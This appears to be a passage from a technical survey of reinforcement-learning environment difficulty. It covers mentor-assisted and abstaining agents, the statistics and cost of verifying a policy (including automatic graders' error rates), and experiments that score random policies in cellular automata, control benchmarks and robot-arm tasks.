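The guarantee is that, as the number of steps *T* grows, the average reward the agent loses compared with the mentor goes to zero, and so does the share of steps on which it asks for help. It holds without resets, for infinitely many states, and with no prior knowledge of the environment. However, the mentor's policy must belong to a known set of policies that is simple enough to learn from examples. Plaut and colleagues require this set to have finite VC or Littlestone dimension, two standard measures of how varied the policies in a set can be. The VC version also requires that the states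 not be too concentrated in a few places.

The share of steps on which an agent asks a question can fall very slowly. If *n* numbers describe a state, the bound on questions over *T* steps grows like *T*^((2*n*+1)/(2*n*+2)). Leaving out constants, the bound allows questions on about 3% of a million steps when *n* = 1 and about 53% when *n* = 10. It falls to 1% after 100 million steps in the first case and 10^44 in the second. An earlier bound by Ronald Ortner and Daniil Ryabko, for environments with infinitely many states where every mistake is recoverable, has the same exponent, so the slow rate is not peculiar to environments with traps.

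The agent also aims only to match its mentor, so it performs poorly if the mentor does. Plaut and colleagues report that Kosoy proved a stronger result in 2019 for finitely many states. In that setting, the agent can approach the best possible reward even with a mediocre mentor, as long as the mentor takes only safe actions and has some chance of taking the best one. But the method assumes a finite list of possible environments.

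A mentor may be too expensive or may not be available in time. Liaw and Plaut (2025), in *Learning When Not to Learn*, study an agent that can abstain instead. In each round, the agent sees an input and either abstains, for a reward of 0, or commits to a policy it learned earlier. The reward for committing is at most 1 but can be arbitrarily negative. Abstaining is always safe, but the agent doesn't learn what would have happened if it had committed.

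Liaw and Plaut assume that similar inputs give similar rewards and that committing is beneficial for the most familiar input. Their algorithm sets a trusted region around that input, and the region is larger for longer tasks. It commits only inside this region, and only where earlier results haven't shown that committing does harm. If the inputs are independent draws from one fixed distribution, the average loss per round goes to zero. As with the mentor, the guarantee weakens quickly as the number of dimensions grows.

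They also proved that caution is necessary. Suppose the distance from the familiar input is 2 with probability 1/2, 4 with probability 1/4, 8 with probability 1/8 and so on, and that committing earns 1 minus the distance. Each possibility adds 1 to the average distance, so the average is infinite. An agent that always commits in the first round, as many standard algorithms do, therefore has an infinite expected loss in that round.

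But caution can't help if every input is unfamiliar. Suppose a task lasts 1,000 rounds and every input lies at a distance of 1,000. Committing might earn 1 every time, or it might lose 999 every time. An agent that never commits forgoes 1,000 units in the first case, and one that commits even once loses at least 999 in the second. This is the same problem as the choice between heaven and hell, except that the wrong choice leads to one large loss instead of a trap.

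In this model the agent's actions don't affect which inputs come next, so it covers mistakes too harmful to make up for, but not mistakes that change the remaining problem. The model also requires an action that is always safe. A program that reads X-rays can pass a difficult case to a doctor, but a car in fast traffic can't safely do nothing.

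## Calculations of the cost of checking a policy

The verification cost of a policy is the number of steps and episodes it takes to know, with stated confidence, that the policy is acceptable. Anyone can check a finished sudoku in a minute or two by going through its rows, columns and boxes, but a policy for an interactive environment usually has to run before anyone knows how much reward it brings. If chance plays a part, one run isn't enough, because a delivery robot that arrives safely once may do so nine times in ten or one time in three. An agent that searches for a policy by trying candidates has to verify one before it can stop, so verification cost is part of the difficulty of the environment.

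### Levin search step by step

Levin's universal search, the source of the measure Kt, looks for a program whose output passes a given check. It works in phases. In phase *i*, the search does the following:

1. It lists every program of up to *i* bits.
2. It runs each program for at most 2^(*i* − ℓ) steps, where ℓ is the program's length. The steps needed to check the output count toward this limit.
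3. It stops if an output passes the check. Otherwise it starts phase *i* + 1, in which every program gets twice as many steps.

In phase 10, for example, a 3-bit program gets 128 steps and a 10-bit program gets one. A program that would run forever uses only the steps allotted to it.

If no program is the beginning of another, the shares 2^(−ℓ) add up to at most 1, so phase *i* takes at most 2^*i* steps. Suppose the right program has 12 bits and needs 256 steps, including the check. It first gets that many in phase 20, because 2^(20 − 12) = 256. All the phases up to then take at most

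2 + 4 + … + 2^20 < 2^21 ≈ 2.1 million steps.

The exponent 20 is the program's length plus the logarithm of its running time, 12 + 8, as in Kt.

*Optimal Ordered Problem Solver* notes that this search is as fast as the best program for the problem up to a constant factor, but the factor may be huge. In the example it is at least 4,096, and it doubles with each extra bit of program length. However, Levin (2022) notes in *How do humans succeed in tasks like proving Fermat's Theorem* that the search gives a complexity for a single instance of a problem, which a tester needs to grade a particular maze.

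*The Fastest and Shortest Algorithm for All Well-Defined Problems* states explicitly that the method works well only if checking is quick. Checking a string takes almost no time. *Universal Psychometrics Tasks* calculates that if each bit of a wrong output matches the target with probability 1/2, the comparison ends after two bits on average. Checking a policy can take much longer, because a bad policy can look good at first.

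### Repeating the check when results vary

In *Stochastic Tasks*, Hernández-Orallo kept Levin's phases but replaced the single check with a series of trials. Each trial is one episode with a result between 0 and 1. If *r*\* is the best average result that any policy can achieve and ε is the tolerance, an acceptable policy has to average at least *r*\* − ε. The search tests each policy as follows:

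1. It runs one trial and adds the result to the record.
2. It calculates the average result so far, *r̂*, and the variance, σ².
3. It works out how many trials it needs to tell this average from the threshold:

 *n* = *z*²σ² / (*r̂* + ε − *r*\*)²

 where *z* is 1.96 for 95% confidence.
4. If it has run that many, it accepts a policy whose average is above the threshold and rejects one whose average is below. If not, it runs another trial.
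5. If the policy's steps for this phase run out, the search rejects it for now and tries it again in the next phase with twice as many.

The record starts with two invented results, a 0 and a 1. Without them, two identical results would have zero variance, which would end the test immediately. When a policy passes, the search runs extra trials, for instance 30, before it stops.

The formula for *n* comes from the usual confidence interval. The average of *n* independent results has a standard error of σ/√*n*, and it lies within 1.96 standard errors of the true average about 95% of the time. The test has enough trials when 1.96σ/√*n* is no larger than the margin between the policy's average and the threshold. Halving the margin therefore quadruples the number of trials needed.

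The difficulty of an environment μ is then

min over π of [ ℓ(π) + log₂ *S*(π, μ) + log₂ *B*(π, μ) ]

where ℓ(π) is the length of the policy, *S* is the average number of computing steps it takes per trial, and *B* is the number of trials. The first two terms are Kt applied to policies, and the third is the cost of repeating the check. Hernández-Orallo (2017), in *Cognitive Tasks and Difficulty*, again defines difficulty as the logarithm of the steps needed to find the simplest acceptable policy.

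Results between 0 and 1 vary most when half of them are 0 and half are 1, which gives a variance of 1/4. Suppose a policy succeeds in half of its trials and the threshold is 0.4, so the margin is 0.1. Then

*n* = 1.96² × 0.25 / 0.1² = 96.04,

which means 97 trials. With a margin of 0.05, *n* is 384.2 and the test takes 385 trials. (*Universal Psychometrics Tasks* lists 97 trials for a case with a margin of 0.05, which doesn't agree with its own formula.)

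If the policy is 12 bits long and takes 300 steps per trial, the difficulty with a margin of 0.1 is

12 + log₂ 300 + log₂ 97 ≈ 12 + 8.2 + 6.6 = 26.8 bits.

Checking this one policy takes 97 × 300 = 29,100 steps. A search takes roughly 4,096 times as many, or about 119 million. The smaller margin quadruples the work, which adds two bits.

Policies with steadier results take fewer trials to check. Checking a policy that succeeds 90% of the time against a threshold of 80% takes 35 trials instead of 97. In the ten-step lock, which has no randomness, a single ten-step episode proves that a list of pulls is correct. If the last door jams at random in half of all episodes and the threshold is 40%, the check takes 97 episodes, even though the change adds only about a line to the lock's program.

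The formula can also give a high difficulty to an environment where every policy does equally well. *Universal Psychometrics Tasks* describes one that gives a reward of 0 or 0.6 at random whatever the agent does, so every policy averages 0.3. With a threshold of 0.299, every policy is acceptable, but showing this for one of them takes about 346,000 trials. Hernández-Orallo answers that an agent must still check because it doesn't know that all policies are equal. That is reasonable for an agent that has to be sure its policy is acceptable, but an agent that starts acting without checking does as well as any other from the first step.

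### Failures too rare to see

For policies that hardly ever fail, the number of trials depends on how rare a failure has to be. Suppose a tester wants 95% confidence that a policy fails in fewer than 1 in 1,000 episodes. If the true rate were 1 in 1,000, the probability of *n* episodes without a failure would be 0.999^*n*. This has to be at most 0.05, so

*n* ≥ ln 0.05 / ln 0.999 ≈ 2,994.2.

The tester needs 2,995 episodes without a failure, or about 900,000 steps if each episode takes 300. If one failure occurs, the total rises to about 4,740 episodes.

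Even a good policy will often not pass this test. A policy that fails in 1 episode out of 2,000, half the permitted rate, has only a 22% chance of completing 2,995 episodes without a failure. After a failure, the tester must either run more episodes or reject a policy that is good enough.

*Universal Psychometrics Tasks* notes that "even after a million successes we can have a failure". A million successes in a row do show, at 95% confidence, that the failure rate is below about 3 in a million. Whether that is low enough depends on how much harm a failure would do and how many episodes the policy will run after the test.

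The formula for *n* is unreliable here because it assumes a normal distribution. With few failures, the results are far from normal, and before the first failure their measured variance is zero. The two invented results keep *n* from being zero, but they provide no information about how often the policy fails.

### Learning, traps and lucky policies

The calculation also requires the best possible average, *r*\*. Hernández-Orallo proved that the search ends if some computable policy achieves *r*\* and the tester knows its value. If the best policy averages 0.8 but the tester assumes 1, a tolerance of 0.1 makes the threshold 0.9, and the search never ends. If the tester assumes 0.6, the search may stop at a policy that averages 0.5. In a new environment, finding *r*\* can be as hard as finding the best policy.

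The assumption that trials are independent is a more serious problem, because a policy may remember earlier trials and learn from them. Hernández-Orallo allows such memory and admits that the trials are then not independent. In the trap lock, for example, suppose a reset follows each failure, five of the ten correct levers are on the right, and the policy always tries the left lever first. It remembers its mistakes, so it fails five episodes and succeeds in every later one. With a threshold of 0.5, the algorithm rejects it after the fourth failure. By then the record holds six results, counting the invented ones. Their average is 1/6, and the formula requires no more than six results. In the next phase, the policy starts again with an empty memory and makes the same mistakes, so the search never accepts it.

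A tester could ignore the first few episodes, but would have to know how long learning takes. Even without learning, results may be correlated because consecutive episodes share the same weather or opponent. If each result has a correlation of 0.5 with the one before, and the correlation halves with each further episode, the tester needs about three times as many trials, 291 instead of 97.

The assumption that all trials take equally long causes a smaller error, because the formula uses the logarithm of the number of steps. Suppose successful trials take 300 steps, failed trials take 3,000, and half of all trials fail. The average is then 1,650 steps, which adds about 2.5 bits to the difficulty compared with an average of 300.

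If an environment has a trap and cannot be reset, the tester can try a policy only once, but the formula may require 97 trials. The tester would need 97 copies of the environment or a way to reset it, and the formula does not include the cost of either. If the policy falls into the trap half the time, about 48 of the 97 trials end there, which could mean 48 damaged robots. Running policies one after another without resets adds another difficulty, because each one starts where the last one stopped.

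Ariu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Policy Testing in Markov Decision Processes*, avoid this by assuming that a tester can pick any state and action and observe what follows. In the trap lock, the tester could examine position nine without first getting past the other eight. They find that showing whether a policy's return exceeds a threshold, with a small error probability δ, takes at least about *T* × ln(1/δ) samples. The number *T* depends on how closely the environment resembles one in which the verdict would be the opposite, and on how the tester divides the samples among states and actions. Lowering δ from 5% to 0.25% doubles this bound. The bound is specific to the environment and replaces the normal approximation, but few real environments let a tester start from any state.

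Searching through many policies also increases the risk of accepting a bad one by luck. If a search tests 4,000 policies just below the threshold and each has a 2.5% chance of passing, about 100 will pass. The simplest correction divides the permitted error by the number of policies, which raises the number of trials at a margin of 0.1 from 97 to about 480. Looking at the results after every trial causes a similar problem, because each look is another chance to stop on a lucky run. With a nominal error of 5%, a tester who looks ten times at equal intervals and stops at the first significant result has about a 19% chance of finding a difference that doesn't exist. *Universal Psychometrics Tasks* acknowledges that its algorithm may stop too early for this reason, though the extra trials at the end catch some of these mistakes.

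### Estimating a return from old records

Because running a policy is expensive and sometimes dangerous, researchers look for ways to estimate its return without running it. Off-policy evaluation does this with records of other policies. Its classic method, importance sampling, gives more weight to episodes that the new policy would have been more likely to produce. As *Low Variance Off-policy Evaluation with State-based Importance Sampling* (2022) sets out, the weight of an episode is a product over all its steps:

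weight = ∏ π_new(*a*_t | *s*_t) / π_old(*a*_t | *s*_t)

Here *a*_t is the action in state *s*_t at step *t*. Suppose the records of the ten-step lock come from an agent that pulled levers at random, and the new policy always pulls the correct one. A perfect episode then has a weight of 2^10 = 1,024, and every other episode has a weight of zero. On average, only one recorded episode in 1,024 is useful, while running the new policy once would show how well it performs.

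The problem is nearly as bad for policies that are much more alike. Suppose the old policy chose between two actions with equal probability and the new one chooses them with probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4. Each step multiplies the weight by 1.2 or 0.8. The variance of the weight after *T* steps is 1.04^*T* − 1, which is about 50 after 100 steps and 129,000 after 300. If the results are unrelated to the weights, the tester needs about 12 million recorded 300-step episodes to match the precision of 97 episodes run with the new policy.

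Newer versions of importance sampling are designed to slow this growth in variance. Liu, Bacon and Brunskill (2019), in *Understanding the Curse of Horizon in Off-Policy Evaluation via Conditional Importance Sampling*, proved that two popular versions don't always have lower variance than the original in episodes of fixed length. They also gave conditions under which the variance grows polynomially instead of exponentially.

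*Autoregressive Diffusion World Models for Off-Policy Evaluation of LLM Agents* (Liu, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) reports importance-sampling weights spanning 16 to 30 orders of magnitude for language-model agents. Importance sampling tended to rank the agents in the wrong order, with an average rank correlation of −0.61 with their real performance. A learned simulator, which predicts how the environment will respond to the new agent, reached +0.82. But five of the six comparisons covered only five versions of an agent each, made by adding random actions, so the individual correlations are very uncertain. The correlations also concern only the order of the agents, and a tester checking whether an agent passes a threshold needs its actual return.

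Fitted Q-evaluation estimates that return without weights or a simulator. It learns from single recorded steps, using the rule that an action is worth its reward plus the value of whatever the new policy would do next. Repeating this calculation carries the value of a success back to the steps that led to it. *RoboFQE* (Deng, Shin and colleagues, 2026) applied the method to robot arms with cameras and compared it with three learned simulators that generate video of the policy at work. On the longest of four sets of tasks, with up to 520 steps, fitted Q-evaluation's estimate was off by 5.6%, while the simulators' estimates were off by 54% to 69%.

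In another test, the robot had to complete five tasks in a row. It succeeded in 76% of attempts, but all three simulators gave an estimate of 0%. Their estimates for the first task were fairly accurate, but errors in the generated video built up from one task to the next. Fitted Q-evaluation gave 54%, which is much closer but would still fail the policy if the threshold were 70%. Deng and colleagues attribute the low estimate to the data, which contain few examples of the situations a robot reaches only after several successes. Learned values can also be too high when the policy takes actions that are missing from the data. *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism* (2025) finds that longer simulated runs reduce this overestimation, even though errors in the simulation compound.

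Deng and colleagues still had to run real robots for 100 episodes per task to check the accuracy of their estimates. With 100 episodes, a measured success rate has a 95% margin of error of up to about 10 percentage points.

### Graders that make mistakes

After a run, a person or a program has to decide whether it succeeded. This is obvious in the lock, but harder to judge when an agent uses a computer and may take hundreds of actions in several programs. *AgentHorizon* (Lù, Vattikonda and colleagues, 2026) tests how well language models judge such runs. Human annotators recorded pairs of similar tasks, and swapping the instructions within a pair produced runs that looked complete but didn't match their instructions. In one, the instructions asked for a logo with a triangle, but the annotator drew a pentagon, then colored and exported it correctly. The median run had 121 steps.

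Reviewers spent 212.5 hours on 850 of the swapped runs, or 15 minutes each. At that rate, judging 97 episodes takes about 24 hours and judging 2,995 takes about 750 hours.

Automatic judges are cheaper but less reliable. On the harder runs, the best judge, GPT-5.5 with tools for searching the record, accepted 71.8% of the good runs and rejected 90.0% of the bad ones. With these error rates, a policy that really succeeds half the time appears to succeed in

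0.5 × 0.718 + 0.5 × 0.100 ≈ 41%

of its runs. More trials make this figure more precise but don't bring it closer to 50%. A tester who knows the judge's error rates can correct for them. However, a true margin of 0.1 shrinks to about 0.06 in the judge's verdicts, so the test needs about 2.5 times as many trials. A test for rare failures becomes hopeless, since the judge would reject about 845 of 2,995 perfect runs.

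These error rates are probably worse than a tester would usually see. Lù and colleagues chose the harder runs because other models had often misjudged them, and all the bad runs were near misses rather than crashes or obvious failures. On the easier runs, the same judge averaged 92.6% accuracy across good and bad runs. But longer runs seem to make judging harder. In *AgentProcessBench* (2026), models' accuracy at finding the first mistake fell by 11 to 22 percentage points on the longest quarter of runs.

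Graders do better with a detailed list of things to check. In *Continual Learning Exam* (2026), a grading agent agreed with human labels on 96.9% of 732 items from 60 submissions. Each submission had about 12 items, so if the disagreements were independent, about a third of the submissions would contain at least one. Some grading errors come from misreading the answer. *Grading the Grader* (2026) found that a strict automatic grader missed many correct results in data analysis because it took the wrong number from the agent's output. Better answer extraction raised the share of correct results it recognized by 60 percentage points.

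Automatic grading also costs money and takes computing time. *LongSearchEval* (2026) reports 1,037 hours to collect 1,600 long web searches by language models and 318 hours to grade them automatically, with a budget of up to about $2,943. That is about 51 minutes and $1.84 per run, and grading accounts for more than a third of the money. *HGM-Dual* (2026) gives a cost of up to hundreds of dollars for 1,000 test cases of a planning agent. At the *LongSearchEval* rate, 97 runs cost about $180. The 2,995 runs needed to rule out a failure rate of 1 in 1,000 cost about $5,500 and take about 2,500 hours of running time, though a tester can finish sooner by doing many runs in parallel.

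## Experiments that score thousands of policies in one environment

Testing thousands of policies on a robot would take far too long, but a small simulation can run a policy in a fraction of a second. Researchers can therefore generate thousands of policies at random, record the return of each, and see how rare the good ones are. They don't train the policies, so the learning algorithm can't affect the results, but the results do depend on how the researchers generate the policies and whether they reset the environment between them.

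### An agent in a row of cells

In the 2013 paper, Hernández-Orallo ran such an experiment with elementary cellular automata, which are rows of cells that each contain a 0 or a 1. At every step, each cell's new value depends only on its old value and those of its two neighbors. Three cells can form eight patterns, and a rule assigns a 0 or a 1 to each pattern, so there are 2^8 = 256 possible rules. Under rule 164, for example, a cell becomes 1 if the pattern is 111, 101 or 010, and 0 otherwise.

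The row has 21 cells joined in a ring and starts as alternating 0s and 1s, with the agent in the middle. The agent sees its own cell and the two next to it. At each step it can stay or move one cell, and it can also keep, flip, clear or fill a cell. The rule then updates the whole row, and the agent receives a reward for the 1s around it. A 1 in the agent's own cell earns nothing, a 1 right next to it earns 1/4, a 1 two cells away earns 1/8, and so on.

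An agent that does nothing performs badly under rule 164. At the first step, 1s fill almost the whole row. The block of 1s then shrinks from both ends until only the 1 in the agent's own cell is left. Over 300 steps, the agent earns an average reward of about 0.03 per step, out of a maximum of almost 1.

The policies were short programs in a language with six instructions. Each program starts with the action "stay and keep" and modifies it. Two instructions change how the agent moves or writes, two do so only if a remembered bit is 1, and two go back and forth through the memory of what the agent has seen. One instruction is enough for a policy that always moves right, and four are enough for one that also writes a 1 at every step.

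Hernández-Orallo generated 1,900 programs of 1 to 20 instructions and added 100 agents that act at random, for a total of 2,000 policies. Each ran for 300 steps, and its return was its average reward. To estimate a program's Kolmogorov complexity, Hernández-Orallo removed instructions that cancel out and compressed the rest with a standard algorithm. These estimates ranged from 0 to 20, where one unit is roughly one instruction, or 2.6 bits. Compression only roughly approximates Kolmogorov complexity, especially for programs this short.

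### With and without resets

Hernández-Orallo ran the policies in two ways. In the Fresh design, the row returned to its starting pattern before each policy. In the Chained design, there were no resets, so each policy started with the row that the previous one had left behind. The results for four rules were:

| Rule | Mean return, Fresh | Mean return, Chained | Lowest, Fresh | Lowest, Chained | Highest, Fresh | Highest, Chained |
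|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 184 | 0.40 | 0.46 | 0.01 | 0 | 0.99 | 0.97 |
| 110 | 0.56 | 0.57 | 0.27 | 0.28 | 0.73 | 0.74 |
| 122 | 0.58 | 0.57 | 0.30 | 0 | 0.77 | 0.80 |
| 164 | 0.12 | 0.06 | 0.01 | 0 | 0.54 | 0.50 |

Without resets, the mean return under rule 164 fell by half. Hernández-Orallo suggests that many policies leave few 1s behind, which makes it hard for the next policy to earn anything. Under rule 122, the lowest return fell from 0.30 to 0, but the mean hardly changed.

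The rules may explain this. Under all four, a row of 0s stays that way until the agent writes a 1. Under rule 122, a single 1 then spreads along the row. Under rule 164, a single 1 stays where it is, and two adjacent 1s disappear at the next step. A policy can therefore do lasting damage under rule 164 that one lucky action may repair under rule 122.

Hernández-Orallo considers the Fresh design realistic only if the environment is ergodic or bad actions don't lead to traps. The Chained design shows how much earlier actions matter, but it makes a single policy harder to judge, because a good policy may score badly if it runs after a destructive one. With Fresh runs, the simplest policy with the highest return had a complexity of 3 under rule 110 and 11 under rule 164. With Chained runs, its complexity was 7 under both rules.

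The agents that acted at random were much less informative, because their returns were close together under every rule. By contrast, the programs' returns under rule 184 formed clusters near 0.05, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.95, with almost none between 0.8 and 0.9.

### From item response theory to response curves

To turn these returns into a difficulty, Hernández-Orallo borrowed from item response theory, which psychologists use to design tests. In a common version, the probability that a person of ability θ answers a question correctly is

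*p*(θ) = *c* + (1 − *c*) / (1 + e^(−*a*(θ − *b*)))

Here *b* is the question's difficulty, *c* is the chance of guessing the answer, and *a* is the discrimination, which determines how sharply success rises with ability. With *a* = 1.5, *b* = 3 and *c* = 0.1, a person of ability 2 succeeds 26% of the time, one of ability 3 55%, and one of ability 4 84%.

Psychologists estimate these numbers from people's answers, so a question's difficulty depends on who took the test. This is a bigger problem for AI, where it is unclear which systems should count as the population. The tutorial slides *Item Response Theory for NLP* point out that an AI system's measured ability then depends on the abilities of the other systems, and that a new question has no known difficulty.

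Hernández-Orallo replaced the test-takers with the generated policies. The calculation draws policies at random, and each extra unit of complexity halves a policy's chance of being drawn. As before, the threshold for a good enough policy depends on the mean and highest returns. With a tolerance of 25%, the policy's return must cover at least 75% of the distance from the mean to the highest. If *N* draws give an even chance of finding such a policy, the difficulty is log₂ *N*. An ability of θ then corresponds to trying about 2^θ policies, and the environment response curve shows the return an agent can expect at each ability. For rule 184, the difficulty was 4.88 (about 29 policies) with no tolerance and 3.55 (about 12) with a tolerance of 25%.

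### What a larger sample changed

Hernández-Orallo repeated the Chained experiment with 9,500 programs instead of 1,900. The difficulties were:

| Rule | No tolerance, 1,900 | No tolerance, 9,500 | 25% tolerance, 1,900 | 25% tolerance, 9,500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 184 | 4.88 | 5.44 | 3.55 | 3.68 |
| 110 | 8.90 | 12.42 | 3.10 | 8.87 |
| 122 | 8.01 | 8.73 | 7.38 | 7.55 |
| 164 | 8.81 | 10.54 | 8.34 | 9.39 |

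In the smaller sample, rule 110 seemed to have one very rare best policy and many that were nearly as good. It took about 480 draws to find the best one but only about 9 to find one within 25% of it. Hernández-Orallo used this steep drop in difficulty to show how much difficulty can depend on the tolerance. But in the larger sample, the difficulty at 25% tolerance rose from 3.10 to 8.87, or from about 9 draws to about 470. The difficulty with no tolerance rose by less, so the drop shrank from 5.8 units to about 3.6.

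This happened because the larger sample contained a better policy. The highest return under rule 110 rose from 0.74 to 0.81, which raised the threshold at 25% tolerance from about 0.70 to about 0.75. None of the first 1,900 programs reached the new threshold. The complexity of the simplest best policy also rose from 7 to 15.

Hernández-Orallo says that the complexity of the best policy isn't robust, but that the difficulties from the response curves are more robust, especially at tolerances of 5% and 10%. This is true for rule 184, but for rule 110 the difficulties at these tolerances rose by more than two units, so finding a good policy took over four times as many draws. A sample can't give a difficulty above the base-2 logarithm of its size, which is 10.9 for 1,900 programs, so hard environments will look easier than they are.

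### Complex patterns and difficult environments

Despite these uncertainties, the experiment shows that the most complex-looking automaton is not necessarily the most difficult. Hector Zenil and colleagues had measured the complexity of the patterns each automaton produces without an agent, and the order from simplest to most complex was rule 164, 184, 122 and 110. A second method gave the same order.

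With no tolerance, the order from easiest to hardest was 184, 122, 164 and 110 in both samples. At 25% tolerance, the order was 110, 184, 122 and 164 in the smaller sample and 184, 122, 110 and 164 in the larger one. Rule 164 has the simplest patterns but was never among the two easiest environments. Its patterns are simple because most of the 1s disappear, which also makes reward hard to find.

Four rules are too few to estimate how closely pattern complexity and difficulty are related in general. Their rank correlation is 0.4 with no tolerance, and −0.8 or −0.2 at 25% tolerance, depending on the sample. But one clear exception is enough to show that pattern complexity doesn't determine difficulty.

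The length of the environment's program doesn't help either. Hernández-Orallo estimates it at no less than a few thousand bits, while the longest policy takes about 52, so the upper bound proved earlier is useless here. If one counts only the rule number, which is what distinguishes the environments, no two program lengths can differ by much more than 8 bits.

### Guessing the weights of a neural network

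Later researchers applied similar methods to standard benchmarks, with small neural networks as policies. A neural network turns observations into actions using numbers called weights, which training normally adjusts. In random weight guessing, researchers draw the weights at random and test the network without training. In *Analyzing Reinforcement Learning Benchmarks with Random Weight Guessing*, Oller, Glasmachers and Cuccu (2020) tested five control tasks this way. They drew 10,000 networks for each of three network designs and ran every network for 20 episodes.

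In CartPole, an agent pushes a cart left or right to keep a pole upright for up to 200 steps, and the task counts as solved if the agent averages 195 steps. More than 3% of the simplest networks, which have eight weights, solved it without training. At a 3% success rate, guessing the weights takes 33 tries on average to find a solution, and 100 tries have a 95% chance of including one. Oller and colleagues conclude that CartPole is too trivial to test sophisticated algorithms.

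MountainCar was harder. The agent has to get a car to a goal and loses a point for every step until it arrives, up to 200 points. Most networks never reached the goal, so they scored −200. Oller and colleagues note that this large plateau of equal scores is a problem for algorithms that improve step by step, because a small change to a bad network usually doesn't change its score. They recommend algorithms that explore more widely.

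In the version of MountainCar with continuous actions, no network of the simplest design scored above 0, while the best of the largest networks scored 96.1, above the 90 needed to solve the task. How difficult the task looks therefore depends on which networks one tries. Oller and colleagues also tested networks with bias weights, which add a constant to each unit's input. These networks can do everything that the others can, because the bias weights can be zero, but adding the weights made good policies rarer among the guesses in ordinary MountainCar. The top 0.1% of networks without bias weights scored about −149 or better, while at least 99.9% of networks with them scored −200.

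The experiment directly measures how often a random network of a given design succeeds. Oller and colleagues left open how well this rate predicts the performance of learning algorithms.

### Policy information capacity

A year later, Furuta, Matsushima and colleagues (2021), in *Policy Information Capacity*, compared random sampling with the results of trained agents. They also proposed two new measures of how easy a task is. Policy information capacity, or PIC, measures how much the choice of policy tells you about the return:

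PIC = H(*R*) − E[H(*R* | θ)]

H is entropy, which measures uncertainty, *R* is the return of an episode, and θ is the policy's weights. H(*R*) is the uncertainty about the return when you don't know which policy is acting, and the second term is the average uncertainty that remains when you do. PIC is high if different policies earn different returns and each policy's return varies little between episodes. Furuta and colleagues prove that, for normally distributed returns, these two conditions also make it easier to tell which of two policies is better.

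A high PIC doesn't mean that success is common. Suppose all 1,024 sequences of pulls in the trap version of the ten-step lock are equally likely. One sequence succeeds and 1,023 fail, so the PIC is about 0.011 bits. If the goal is instead to fall into the trap, 1,023 succeed and one fails, but the PIC is the same. The PIC is zero both when every policy always receives the maximum reward and when no policy can earn any.

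Their other measure, policy-optimal information capacity (POIC), is meant to reflect success more directly. It replaces the return with a variable that indicates whether an episode was optimal. An episode with return *r* counts as optimal with probability e^((*r* − *r*_max)/η), so high returns matter most. η sets how quickly the probability falls as the return drops below *r*_max, and Furuta and colleagues choose the value that gives the highest POIC. POIC doesn't help with the lock, where it is also 0.011 bits for both goals.

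Furuta and colleagues tested both measures on 13 tasks, from CartPole to a simulated humanoid with 17 controls. They combined network designs with ways of drawing the weights, for 56 combinations in all, and drew 1,000 networks from each. They ran each of the resulting 56,000 policies for 1,000 episodes. For comparison, they collected the scores of 10 to 23 trained agents per task and rescaled the average to a 0-to-1 scale.

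POIC had a correlation of 0.807 with the trained agents' scores, while PIC had one of −0.295, which is too weak to distinguish from chance with 13 tasks. Without the three tasks with the highest POIC, the correlation for POIC was 0.780. The random networks' average scores had a correlation of 0.139 with those of the trained agents. In Hopper, where a simulated leg has to hop forward, random networks averaged 0.007 and trained agents 0.619. The average return of random policies is therefore a poor predictor of how well an agent can learn, although a suitable summary of their returns may be a better one.

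The measures also changed with the reward. Furuta and colleagues varied how close a robot arm had to get to its target. When they increased the allowed distance from 0.01 to 0.15, PIC rose from 0.024 to 0.561, and the score of an agent trained with PPO rose from 0.009 to 0.586. When they varied the network design instead, the results depended on how they drew the weights. For a simulated walker, the correlation between PIC and the trained agent's score was 0.78 with one method and −0.97 with another.

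### A test with robot arms

A difficulty measure is hard to check on tasks as different as balancing a pole and running. In *Issues with Measuring Task Complexity via Random Policies in Robotic Tasks*, Nkhumise, Talamali and Gilra (2026) therefore used simulated arms whose relative difficulty they already knew. Two arms had one joint and were 1 and 1.65 meters long, and the third had two joints and a total length of 1.65 meters. Each arm had to reach a random target, and the reward was either dense, based on the arm's distance from the target, or sparse, given only when it arrived.

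They first confirmed the expected order by training agents. The short arm was easiest and the two-joint arm was hardest, and dense rewards made learning faster. With sparse rewards, the standard algorithm failed on the two-joint arm until they added a method that learns from missed targets. They then measured PIC and POIC with 10,000 random networks per task. Higher values should mean easier tasks:

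| Arm | PIC, dense | PIC, sparse | POIC × 1,000, dense | POIC × 1,000, sparse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One joint, 1 m | 4.01 | 0.085 | 2.63 | 1.96 |
| One joint, 1.65 m | 4.15 | 0.071 | 4.11 | 1.20 |
| Two joints, 1.65 m | 4.20 | 0.046 | 0.73 | 0.95 |

Both measures ranked the arms correctly by difficulty with sparse rewards. With dense rewards, PIC incorrectly ranked the two-joint arm as the easiest, and POIC incorrectly ranked the longer one-joint arm as easier than the short one. POIC also rated the two-joint arm as easier with sparse rewards than with dense ones, although an agent learns much faster with dense rewards. The high correlation that Furuta and colleagues found across very different tasks therefore doesn't guarantee that POIC can rank similar tasks correctly.

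Nkhumise and colleagues suggest that the random networks cover too small a region of the possible policies, and that this region stays fixed while a learning agent's policy changes as it improves. They propose measuring PIC and POIC repeatedly during training, using random networks close to the agent's current one. The result would then depend on the learning algorithm, which random sampling was supposed to avoid.

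### Guessing near a trained model

Good policies that are too rare to find by guessing among random networks can be common near a trained one, so where the guesses are made can matter more than how many there are. In *Neural Thickets*, Gan and Isola (2026) added random noise to the weights of trained language models, kept the 50 best of several thousand versions, and let them vote on each answer. On a set of school math problems, this raised the accuracy of a three-billion-parameter model from 79.8% to 87.1%. The same method scored close to zero with untrained models of any size.

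But guessing can improve a model's answers without finding better ways to solve problems. In one test on these math problems, Gan and Isola attributed 19.0 percentage points of the accuracy to fixing the format of answers that were already right, and 12.3 to solving problems that the original model got wrong. *Rethinking Neural Thickets Without Weight Perturbations* (2026) left another model's weights unchanged and added random noise only to its output scores, which raised its accuracy on a math test from 63.3% to 81.3%, compared with 74.7% for noise in the weights. Most of these tasks also require only a single answer, so they don't show whether guessing would work as well when an early mistake changes what comes next.

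### Learners that use feedback

Random sampling doesn't account for what an agent could learn from one policy before trying the next. Hernández-Orallo acknowledges that an agent with a promising policy will usually modify it instead of starting from scratch, and that an agent with a model of the environment can reject some policies without trying them.

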